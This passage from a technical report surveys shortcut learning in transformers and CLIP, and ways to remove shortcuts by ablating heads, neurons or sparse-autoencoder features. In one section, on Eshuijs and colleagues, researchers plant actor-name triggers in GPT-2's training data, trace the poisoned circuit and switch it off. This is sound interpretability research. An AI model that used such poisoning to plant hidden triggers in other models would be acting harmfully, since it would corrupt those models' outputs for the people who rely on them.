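Nine heads appeared in all 24 of these subnetworks. If 12 subnetworks each kept a random 30% of the 144 heads, they would be expected to share 144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008 heads. But more overlap than chance is expected here, because every mask was chosen to match the full model's predictions, so useful heads would recur. The overlap shows that the nine heads matter on MNLI, but not that the generalizing solution needs them.

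Checkpoints from training add to the evidence. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned one from just before the model began to generalize and found the same nine heads. They also tracked effective size, the size of the smallest subnetwork that matches the model, throughout training. It stayed about the same on MNLI but grew steeply on HANS. In the arithmetic networks, by contrast, effective size fell as a small generalizing circuit took over.

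Some of this growth follows from the definition. Early in training, the model gets almost none of these HANS pairs right, so any small subnetwork that follows the shortcut will match it. But the later model did not switch to a different small subnetwork, though it could have. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that BERT first learns a core of heads that compute simple features, then adds heads that use the core's output. They call the nine heads the heuristic core and the heads added later counter-heuristic.

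Four of the nine heads attend mainly to words that occur in both sentences, and some of the rest attend to the previous or next token. The heads in the upper layers are harder to interpret, but often attend to the special token that separates the two sentences.

### What removing the core heads did

Bhaskar and colleagues then ablated each core head in the full model. A selection of the results, in percent correct, shows how little MNLI accuracy reveals about the damage:

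| Ablated heads | MNLI | Swapped roles | Clause after "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 33.5 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 28.2 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 |
| These three together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 37.6 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 41.1 |

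Removing one head in layer 4 lowered the score on swapped roles by 41.3 points and the score on MNLI by only 0.4 points. Removing a typical head from outside the core lowered the swapped-roles score by 0.5 points, so the large drop was not a general effect of removing a head.

The heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 all match repeated words and probably do the same job as the overlap heads in the second toy model, which has the contained layout. Without these heads, BERT can't detect the swap, but other components still push its output toward "entailment".

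Bhaskar and colleagues describe the damage from removing all three heads as superadditive, meaning that it exceeds the sum of the separate losses. That is true of only two of the four types:

| Type of pair | Sum of the three separate losses | Loss when all three go |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | 41.3 + 18.1 + 16.4 = 75.8 | 83.1 |
| Preposition | 31.7 + 13.3 + 14.9 = 59.9 | 62.4 |
| Clause after "if" | 11.8 + 4.8 + 4.5 = 21.1 | 12.9 |
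| Clause after a verb | 20.7 + 10.4 + 9.8 = 40.9 | 28.7 |

In the last row, the joint loss could not have reached the sum because the model started at only 33.4%. For the "if" pairs, a larger joint loss was possible but did not occur.

Superadditive losses, where removing heads together hurts more than the sum of removing each alone, would also be weak evidence that the heads depend on one another. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2.5 points and each of three heads independently contributes 1 point. Removing any one head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all three flips it. The direction of the effect is more informative, because removing heads that detect word overlap made the model more likely to answer "entailment". If those heads fed only the shortcut, removing them would have made that answer less likely. Even so, Bhaskar and colleagues inferred the dependence from ablations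 and did not trace connections from the core heads to particular later ones.

The core heads also differ from one another. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on "if" clauses from 33.0% to 41.1%, and on clauses after a verb from 33.4% to 38.7%. Head 11 in layer 8 attends to repeated words, as the three early heads do, but removing it slightly improved accuracy on all four types. So we can't tell from a head's attention pattern whether it is safe to remove.

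These two late heads may use the signs of overlap to push the model toward answering "entailment", which would make them better targets. But removing either one also lowered the MNLI score by about 2 points. The reported ablations on HANS cover only non-entailed pairs, where a model that just answered "entailment" less often would show the same gains.

### Paraphrases and other models

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Word overlap is a useful shortcut here too. The PAWS test set includes pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?", which use the same words but differ in meaning. BERT scored 91.2% on QQP but only 14.8% on PAWS pairs of this kind.

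Eight heads appeared in every QQP subnetwork, and five of them also belonged to the MNLI core. Removing head 0 in layer 4 again did the most damage, reducing PAWS accuracy from 14.8% to 3.3% while QQP accuracy fell by only 1 point. Since the same heads mattered after fine-tuning on two different tasks, pretrained BERT may already have used them to match words. As on MNLI, removing some upper heads helped a little, with the largest gain, 2.3 points, coming from head 6 in layer 11. PAWS is weaker evidence than HANS because the model generalized poorly to it even before any heads were removed.

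In RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design as BERT, the core had 11 heads and the losses were smaller. The most damaging single ablation reduced accuracy on the preposition pairs from 93.2% to 73.9%, and on swapped roles from 99.4% to 89.8%.

GPT-2, which reads text only from left to right, fits the account less well. It scored above 30% on only one type of non-entailed pair, the clause after "if", where it reached 47.4%. Bhaskar and colleagues found that removing either of two core heads lowered this to 34.5%, but removing head 5 in layer 5 raised it to 57.6%. Removing that head also lowered accuracy on both types of entailed pair they tested, from 88.8% to 85.1% on one and by half a point on the other, and lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points. So losses on entailed pairs offset part of the gain, but not all of it.

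### Can removing components ever help?

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that ablating the heuristic components cannot make the model more robust. Their results support this for the early word-matching heads but not for every core head, as GPT-2 shows, and they don't rule out some other combination of heads. The search chose masks to reproduce the full model's predictions, including its mistakes, so it didn't favor subnetworks that generalize better.

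Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, searched for such subnetworks directly. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works on all the training data, but the correct rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. At one checkpoint, the model followed the correct rule on 30% of the sentences where the two rules disagree. Ahuja and colleagues then pruned its attention heads in three ways:

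| What the pruning rewarded | Accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Right answers on the training data | 23% |
| Right answers on 100 examples where the rules disagree | 100% |
| Right answers on the training data and wrong ones on those 100 examples | 0% |

Pruning on the training data alone reduced generalization, as it did in BERT. With 100 informative examples, removing whole heads was enough to recover the correct rule. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so the pruning did not create the rule. Models with only one head per layer had no subnetwork that followed either the correct rule or the shortcut, perhaps because separating the two rules requires more heads.

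A subnetwork that scores well may still contain a shortcut. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. The full model correctly translated 47.0% of sentences where such phrases described indirect objects, while a subnetwork correctly translated 91.4%. Kumon and Yanaka then erased information about sentence structure from the subnetwork's activations. Accuracy fell to almost zero when they erased information about where phrases begin and end, but not when they erased information about which words depend on which. They concluded that the subnetwork relied partly on a solution that does not use sentence structure.

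Masking individual weights can improve generalization in BERT itself. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) froze a fine-tuned BERT model and trained a mask with a loss that gives less weight to examples a weak, biased model already gets right. The mask raised HANS accuracy from 61.97% to 68.69% but lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.38% to 81.85%. A mask trained with an ordinary loss raised HANS accuracy only to 64.16%.

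Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, trained masks on examples in which overlap does not predict the label. With 20% to 70% of the weights in BERT's transformer layers removed, the model reached nearly 100% on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed close to the full model's. But masks also achieved very high HANS accuracy in pretrained BERT without fine-tuning. Choosing which of 84 million weights to keep can evidently teach a network much of a task, so these results don't show that the fine-tuned model already contained the generalizing solution. Bhaskar and colleagues masked whole heads partly to avoid this problem. The origin of the solution matters less to someone who only wants a better model.

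### Larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues studied only classification tasks, and their GPT-2 and BERT models were small by current standards, at 117 to 125 million parameters. They warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalize differently.

Some larger models do seem to contain a correct mechanism that a shortcut overrides. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without. Given "An animal that cannot fly is a", a model may answer "bird". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, but adding the negation shifted its scores towards that answer in 97.4% of the pairs.

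Zhou and colleagues then disabled attention from a chosen layer to the end of the network by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. All six models improved, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. These figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because they come from the layer that worked best for each model. The results fit the pattern in BERT, where removing late core heads sometimes helped and removing early ones did harm.

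*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) describes a similar arrangement behind the errors that language models make when a problem needs more reasoning steps than usual. Some heads promote wrong answers, and removing them lets the heads that support the correct answer determine the output.

Larger models can still use the same components for different tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and finds 17 components shared by all six, 14 of which are MLP layers. In BERT, too, every subnetwork kept all the MLP layers. But two tasks can use different features within the same layer, so tasks that share a layer don't always share a computation.

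### Strengthening the heads that generalize

If the generalizing solution needs the early heads, a developer could leave them alone and amplify the counter-heuristic heads. Bhaskar and colleagues did not try this. The closest test is in *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), which used a different task. Seven language models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, had to close the right number of brackets in a line of code.

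Rai and colleagues looked at what each head adds directly to the scores of the possible answers. Most heads were reliable for only one number of closing brackets, but a few were reliable for several. In CodeLlama-7B, a single head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. The researchers ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on lines that needed three or four closing brackets.

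The edit had little effect on general coding ability when it was limited to 20 heads. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, CodeLlama-7B fell from 30.48% to 29.87% and Llama2-7B rose from 11.58% to 17.07%. However, all the bracket problems followed a few fixed templates, which Rai and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the benefit.

GPT-2 Medium reached about 100% accuracy when Rai and colleagues amplified its ten most reliable heads. Accuracy fell to 4% when they also amplified five heads that matter for the task but affect the output only through later components, and to nearly zero when they added ten such heads instead of five.

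In BERT, the word-matching heads in layers 2 to 4 are of this indirect kind, so amplifying them would be risky. Counter-heuristic heads that act directly on the final classification look more promising, but MNLI accuracy can't be used to find them, because it barely changes even when the most important heads are ablated. Finding them would require examples like those in HANS, where the shortcut and the generalizing solution give different answers.

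## When does switching off shortcut heads or neurons work?

Removing BERT's word-matching heads did harm because the model needed them to compare roles. A shortcut based on actors' names was much easier to remove from GPT-2. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) introduced the shortcut, found the attention heads that acted on it and switched them off, with almost no effect on ordinary reviews.

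They fine-tuned GPT-2 to label two-sentence extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews (72 of 24,862), they inserted an actor's name that matched the label, using one actor for positive reviews and another for negative ones. One of their pairs was Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones, an arbitrary choice. They then tested the model on about 10,000 other reviews, each with its original name and with each of the two actors. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over four trained models:

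| Review | Positive actor | Original name | Negative actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 points on negative ones. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified nearly every review that contained a misleading name.

### Finding the heads with path patching

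Path patching measures how much one component affects the output along a chosen route through the network. It compares two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. Here, one review named the negative actor and the other had a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens. The effect is measured by the logit difference, the gap between the scores of the two labels:

LD(z) = z · (u_neg − u_pos)

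The vectors u_neg and u_pos are the ones the model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for each label. Since the stream is a sum, *z* can be the whole stream or the output of a single component. The method takes three runs:

1. Run the review with the negative actor and record the logit difference.
2. Run the review with the random name and store the output of every component.
3. Run the first review again, but replace one component's output with the stored version along the chosen route only. Everything off that route still receives the original output.

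If the logit difference changes a lot in the third run, that component was passing on information about the name.

Eshuijs and colleagues first patched the direct route from each component to the output, using 200 positive reviews. Only a few late attention heads, which they called the label heads, mattered. The main one was head 2 in layer 11, GPT-2's last layer (numbering starts at 0). They then patched the routes that reach the output through the label heads' value vectors. The first MLP layer had the largest effect, and several later MLP layers had smaller ones.

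The shortcut therefore seems to work in two stages. The first MLP layer adds information about the actor to the residual stream at the name. The label heads then read that information and push the answer towards one label.

Eshuijs and colleagues tested how much of the shortcut this circuit accounts for by taking reviews with random names and patching in only the circuit's activations from the negative actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews actually named the actor. By their calculation, the circuit reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, which means that much of the effect comes from outside the circuit.

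### Tracing a head's output back to a word

Path patching requires knowing the shortcut in advance, because someone has to write the version of the input without it. Eshuijs and colleagues also developed head-based token attribution, which scores every token in a review:

HTA(i) = Σ_h A_Ti · LD(W_O W_V x_i)

Here *T* is the last token, where the model gives its answer, A_Ti is head *h*'s attention from *T* to token *i*, and W_O W_V x_i is what the head would copy from token *i*. The sum covers only heads whose output has a logit difference above a threshold. If 60% of a head's attention is on "Sandler", and what it would copy from that token has a logit difference of 5, the head adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the token's score.

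The scores separated planted names from random ones more clearly than two standard attribution methods did. In a review without a planted name, the method also picked out the rating "4/10", a shortcut that occurs naturally in the data. The method can mislead when earlier layers have already gathered the meaning of a whole sentence at one token, such as the full stop, because that token would then get the high score.

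### What happened when they removed the heads

Eshuijs and colleagues then ablated the label heads:

| Review | Name | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive | Negative actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative | Original | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative | Positive actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The average accuracy loss from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. Accuracy fell by 8.3 and 13.9 points on reviews where the planted name agreed with the label, as expected when a model stops relying on the name.

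After the ablation, the positive actor still caused a drop of 11.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the negative actor. The main path-patching experiment used only the negative actor, so the ablation may have missed some heads that respond to the positive one. Eshuijs and colleagues do not describe separate data for choosing the heads. That could make the result look better than it is, but choosing only a few heads leaves little room to overfit 10,000 reviews.

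The edit probably worked because the model had little other use for these heads. Recognizing an actor does not help it understand "I dozed off". The label heads also come at the end of the network, where few later components can depend on their output. The first MLP layer, by contrast, processes every word. Eshuijs and colleagues left it alone and removed only the heads that converted the name into a label.

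Rarer shortcuts were harder to isolate, so rarity doesn't seem to explain why this one was easy to remove. Path patching found a few strongly involved components when planted names were common. When the names were very rare, the effect was spread over more components, and the most important head hardly distinguished the planted name from a random one.

The most important heads also varied between models. With four different pairs of actors, head 2 in layer 11 was among the top three in only three of the models, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each model. Later heads can also compensate for removed heads.

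### Background heads in CLIP

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, learned the background shortcut without anyone deliberately planting it. It classifies a photograph by turning it into a vector and finding the closest description, such as "A photo of a waterbird". The Waterbirds test set, like the example at the start of this report, contains birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

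In 2023, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt showed that CLIP's image vector is a sum that includes a separate term for each attention head, and that short texts can describe what many of the heads represent. A person can read these descriptions and switch off the heads that seem to represent backgrounds. Yeo, Mao and colleagues tested this on three sizes of CLIP in *Debiasing CLIP* (2025). Average accuracy rose, and worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.3% in the smallest model, from 44.5% to 61.8% in the middle one and from 50.3% to 58.7% in the largest.

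The head descriptions came from a different set of images, so these gains do not depend on choosing heads to suit Waterbirds. But the same edit lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points on CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass.

Yeo and colleagues replaced the human judgement with a comparison. Among images whose background doesn't match the bird, they compared the heads that contribute most when CLIP is wrong with those that contribute most when it is right. The first group should contain the shortcut heads and the second the heads that recognize birds. They applied mean ablation to the shortcut heads and strengthened the bird heads. To strengthen a head with output *z*, they used

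z ← z + u (z · u) / (u · u)

where *u* is a direction that separates the two classes. This doubles the part of the head's output that lies along *u*. They got the directions by asking GPT-4o to list visual differences between the two kinds of bird and subtracting CLIP's vectors for the two descriptions. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, shows what each step contributed:

| Edit | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
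|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablate shortcut heads | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthen bird heads | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Ablation alone helped in all three models and also raised average accuracy by about 3 points. Strengthening the bird heads helped more, and it worked in CLIP without removing anything. Bhaskar and colleagues did not try this kind of edit in BERT.

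Yeo and colleagues chose the heads on Waterbirds' validation images and measured accuracy on its test images. For the smallest model, they had to choose the heads using only mismatched images. When they used all the validation images, they mistook shortcut heads for bird heads and strengthened them, and worst-group accuracy after both edits was 15% instead of 73.3%.

Ablating the shortcut heads found in Waterbirds and strengthening class-related heads raised accuracy on CounterAnimal by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Heads for gender transferred better, at least in the smallest model. Yeo and colleagues found these using pictures of people at work, then ablated them and used words such as "evil" to search a separate set of faces. A measure of gender imbalance in the results fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in the smallest model, but only from 13.3 to 12.0 in the largest.

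The ablated Waterbirds heads seem to link backgrounds to birds rather than represent the backgrounds themselves. Removing them reduced CLIP's ability to identify the background much less than removing the heads that represent it did. For gender, Yeo and colleagues found that the same heads both represented gender and linked it to other attributes.

### Neurons that store exceptions

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) zeroed the one to three neurons with the largest weights or gradients in an image network trained on Waterbirds. A "neuron" here is a channel, which applies one filter across the whole image. Zeroing the three with the largest weights changed training accuracy on water birds over land by 10.7 points, but test accuracy on such images by only 0.3 points. Training accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds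 changed by less than 1 point.

You and colleagues conclude that these neurons help memorize the mismatched training images. If so, the neurons store exceptions to the background rule, while the rule itself is stored elsewhere. Removing them then makes the network forget some exceptions without reducing its reliance on backgrounds, so it does no better on new images. The memorization was also far from complete, since the network correctly classified only 69.6% of the training images of water birds over land and 47.8% of those of land birds over water.

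The neurons proved more useful in further training. At the start of each pass through the data, You et al. made a copy of the network without the top 0.01% of neurons. They then trained the full network to classify the images correctly while producing features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on the test images rose from 64.0% to 80.9%.

That gain came from retraining the network, and it depended heavily on the schedule. Starting the second phase after 30 passes instead of 40 reduced the improvement from 16.9 points to 1.9, and stopping that phase after 10 passes instead of 20 left the network 9 points worse than before.

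### Pruning the most influential neurons

A developer may want to adapt a language model to a new task without knowing which shortcuts it uses. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that some neurons produce confident answers through patterns that held in earlier data but don't hold in the new task. They score each neuron *j* by gradually scaling its weights up from zero to their actual value, w_j:

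score(j) = w_j · ∫₀¹ ∇M(αw_j) dα

M is the score of the model's top answer, and ∇M is its gradient with respect to the neuron's weights. The integral equals M(w_j) − M(0), the amount by which the top answer's score would fall without the neuron. This step needs no labels because it uses the model's own answer, correct or not.

A high score doesn't show that a neuron is harmful, so Ali and colleagues try removing the top-scoring 5%, 10% and so on of the neurons in one layer at a time. They keep the layer and percentage that give the best accuracy, choosing them with the same ten examples they used to score the neurons.

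The gains held up on separate test sets, even though ten examples are very few for comparing more than 200 combinations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and from 88.9% to 92.1% on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Removing random neurons made almost no difference. Across five random choices of the ten examples, BoolQ scores had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points.

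These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than those of the actor experiment, because Ali and colleagues did not test a known shortcut. The pruned neurons might simply have been a poor fit for the new task or its answer format. They also chose a separate edit for each task and did not report whether pruning a model for one task made it worse at the others.

### Blocking attention to one kind of token

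A shortcut can also be spread over so many heads that removing them destroys the model before it removes the shortcut. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) found this in Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses among several options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a description that defines it. Laya places a marker token in front of each option and computes the option's score there.

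Khan and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Laya should choose options by their descriptions, but it often chooses by their names. When the researchers moved each name to another option's description, the model chose the originally correct name on 58.8% of 951 questions, even though that name now had the wrong description.

They tried ablating the heads that contributed most to the shortcut. They also tried a narrower edit, in which they set the attention from each marker to its own option's name to zero in every head of layers 14 to 17, out of 28. The heads could still move information between all other tokens. Khan and colleagues chose both edits using two sets of options and measured the shortcut on two others:

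| Edit | Follows the moved name (%) | Accuracy with names in place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| Ablate top 10 heads | 66.9 | 87.5 |
| Ablate top 40 heads | 40.6 | 74.7 |
| Ablate top 80 heads | 29.4 | 41.9 |
| Block attention from markers to names | 19.4 | 90.0 |

The right-hand column covers all four sets of options. The narrower edit did less damage because it removes only the name's direct route to the marker, not a head's whole output. When Khan and colleagues instead blocked attention from markers to descriptions in the same layers, the model followed the moved name on 90.6% of questions. The two sources of evidence evidently compete in the same layers, and often in the same heads, but an edit can still separate them by which tokens the heads attend to.

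The right edit was hard to predict. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the model would read names in the first third of its layers and that ten heads would account for at least half of the effect. Both predictions were wrong. The heads' attention patterns didn't help either, because how much a head attended to names barely correlated with how much removing it weakened the shortcut.

They also examined a version of Laya they had trained on examples with changed names. It followed the moved name on only 11.2% of a sample of questions, but on 55.9% when they blocked attention to the descriptions. Training had made the model give the descriptions more weight, but it could still use the names.

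Blocking attention to names harms the model in a way that ordinary accuracy does not measure. On the full set of 951 questions, accuracy with names in place was 86.4% before the edit and 86.5% after it. But when Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, leaving only the names to identify the options, the edit reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%. For that reason, they present the edit as a way to study the model and do not recommend it for practical use.

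## Do learned features isolate a shortcut better than whole heads do?

When Khan and colleagues removed enough heads to weaken Laya's shortcut, they also ruined its ordinary accuracy. Heads and neurons are coarse units because a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons and their directions overlap. This is called superposition.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

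| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Teaching | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero removes "female" but also distorts the other two concepts. A text about a woman in medicine has the activations (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). It would be cleaner to identify the active concepts and subtract only (1, 0), which would leave "medicine" unchanged. Real networks have the same problem, though with many more dimensions and smaller overlaps.

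### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, without labels, to find these concepts in a larger model's activations. It processes an activation vector *x* in three steps:

1. It encodes *x* as a long list of feature activations, f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list is usually several times longer than *x*.
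2. It keeps only a few features active. The original design does this with a penalty during training, while some later ones keep a fixed number of the largest activations.
3. It reconstructs the vector as x̂ = Σ_i f_i v_i + b, where v_i is the direction of feature *i*.

In the original design, training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes active features, with λ setting the balance.

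Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from such features instead of heads or neurons. They kept whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct as an error term, ε = x − x̂, and added it back, so the model behaved normally until they edited a feature. They then estimated how much removing each feature would change a measure *m* of the model's output:

effect of removing feature i ≈ −f_i · ∂m/∂f_i

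This estimates the effects of many features at once. To improve accuracy, they averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. The circuit consists of the features and error terms with large effects, plus the important connections between them.

They first tested these circuits on subject-verb agreement. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small language model, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The comparison favours features because each error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

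### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then used the features to remove a shortcut from a classifier of professions. They took biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset with labels for profession and gender, and trained only on male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted every training label perfectly. They call their method SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming):

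1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations and find the feature circuit behind its answers.
2. Have a person inspect each feature in the circuit, using the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still removed.

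The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia-70M's circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the circuit of the larger Gemma-2-2B. They measured accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender when "nurse" counts as female and "professor" as male. A perfect profession classifier would score 50% on this measure.

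| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Remove random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Remove gender neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
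| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence on gender in both models. In Gemma it also damaged the classifier, which got only half of the worst group right until retraining raised this to 92.9%. Retraining didn't bring the shortcut back, even though gender still predicted every label, so the edited activations probably contained little gender information that a linear classifier could easily use. This retraining changed only the linear classifier, but researchers can also block features while fine-tuning the whole model.

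Marks and colleagues gave the neuron test an advantage by using the balanced labels to find the neurons that contributed most to gender predictions, because they could not interpret the neurons well enough to choose by hand. Removing these neurons still left much of the shortcut in Pythia and made Gemma slightly worse, apparently because the same neurons helped to identify professions. However, they removed only as many neurons as features, and a behaviour is usually spread over many more neurons than features. They did not test whole attention heads, so the experiment supports features over heads only indirectly.

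The concept bottleneck trains a classifier only on how similar the model's representation is to each of a list of concepts, and leaves the model itself unedited. In Gemma, this worked better than SHIFT without retraining but worse than SHIFT with retraining.

### Comparison with linear erasure

Linear concept erasure is a simpler way to remove gender. It multiplies the activations by a matrix *P* chosen so that

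Cov(Px, z) = 0

where *z* is the gender label. No linear classifier can then predict gender from the result. LEACE, a standard method of this kind, meets the condition while changing the activations as little as possible.

Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with LEACE, and LEACE could not have worked with only their training set. When every professor is male and every nurse female, the gender label *z* and the profession label *y* are identical, so erasing one erases the other. LEACE needs examples that break this pattern, such as female professors. SHIFT has an advantage when no such examples exist, because it relies instead on a person who can recognize a gender feature.

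Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, varied how strongly gender predicted whether a biography in the same dataset described a professor. The stronger the correlation, the more profession information LEACE removed along with gender. Their own method, SPLICE, adds a second condition:

P · Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

SPLICE preserves the linear relation between the activations and profession, and it gave higher accuracy than LEACE when the correlation was strong. But Holstege and colleagues proved that the two methods give identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained afterwards without regularization (a penalty on the classifier's weights), because both delete the same directions. SPLICE can therefore outperform LEACE only if the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with regularization.

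More thorough erasure can do more damage to the main task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) covers methods that also target gender cues a linear classifier can't use, and reports that the strongest of them made the biographies' representations less useful for predicting profession.

An SAE edit can disrupt a model less than a projection does because it changes *x* only when the feature is active. In the two-neuron example, projecting out the "female" direction distorts *x* for every text about medicine, whereas removing an ideal "female" feature changes *x* only for texts about women. *SteerRM* (2026) provides some evidence from reward models, which score the answers of language models and often favour Markdown formatting. Suppressing the average difference between formatted and plain answers reduced accuracy almost to chance, while suppressing SAE features for formatting largely preserved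 the models' ability to judge content.

### Splitting, absorption and the error term

An SAE may spread one concept over several features. In a larger SAE, for example, a "math" feature may split into "algebra" and "geometry" features. Removing the whole concept then requires finding all of its features.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing "short" with both features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature halfway between them can represent the same vector with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The SAE therefore gets a lower penalty by merging the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature off for that word.

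They found this in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Its "starts with S" feature responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". The "short" feature supplied that word's first letter instead, and it stopped affecting the model's spelling answer once the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from it. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested. In the biographies, a feature for "actress" could likewise absorb "female". Removing the general "female" feature would then leave gender information wherever "actress" appears.

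The error term can also contain part of a shortcut, which a person inspecting the features would not see. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into a part that can be predicted linearly from the activations and a part that can't, and finds that both affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that the error of general-purpose SAEs contains much linear structure that their features could have represented. Deleting the error term would remove any part of the shortcut it contains, but it also damages the model.

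### Testing feature removal across many autoencoders

SHIFT's best results come from one pair of professions and two models, with a person choosing the features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) automated the choice to test more SAEs. One version used a language model to judge the features. A faster version trained a classifier to predict gender and removed the features that contributed most to its predictions.

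Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the faster version part of a benchmark, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal, and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. The score is

S = (A_edited − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

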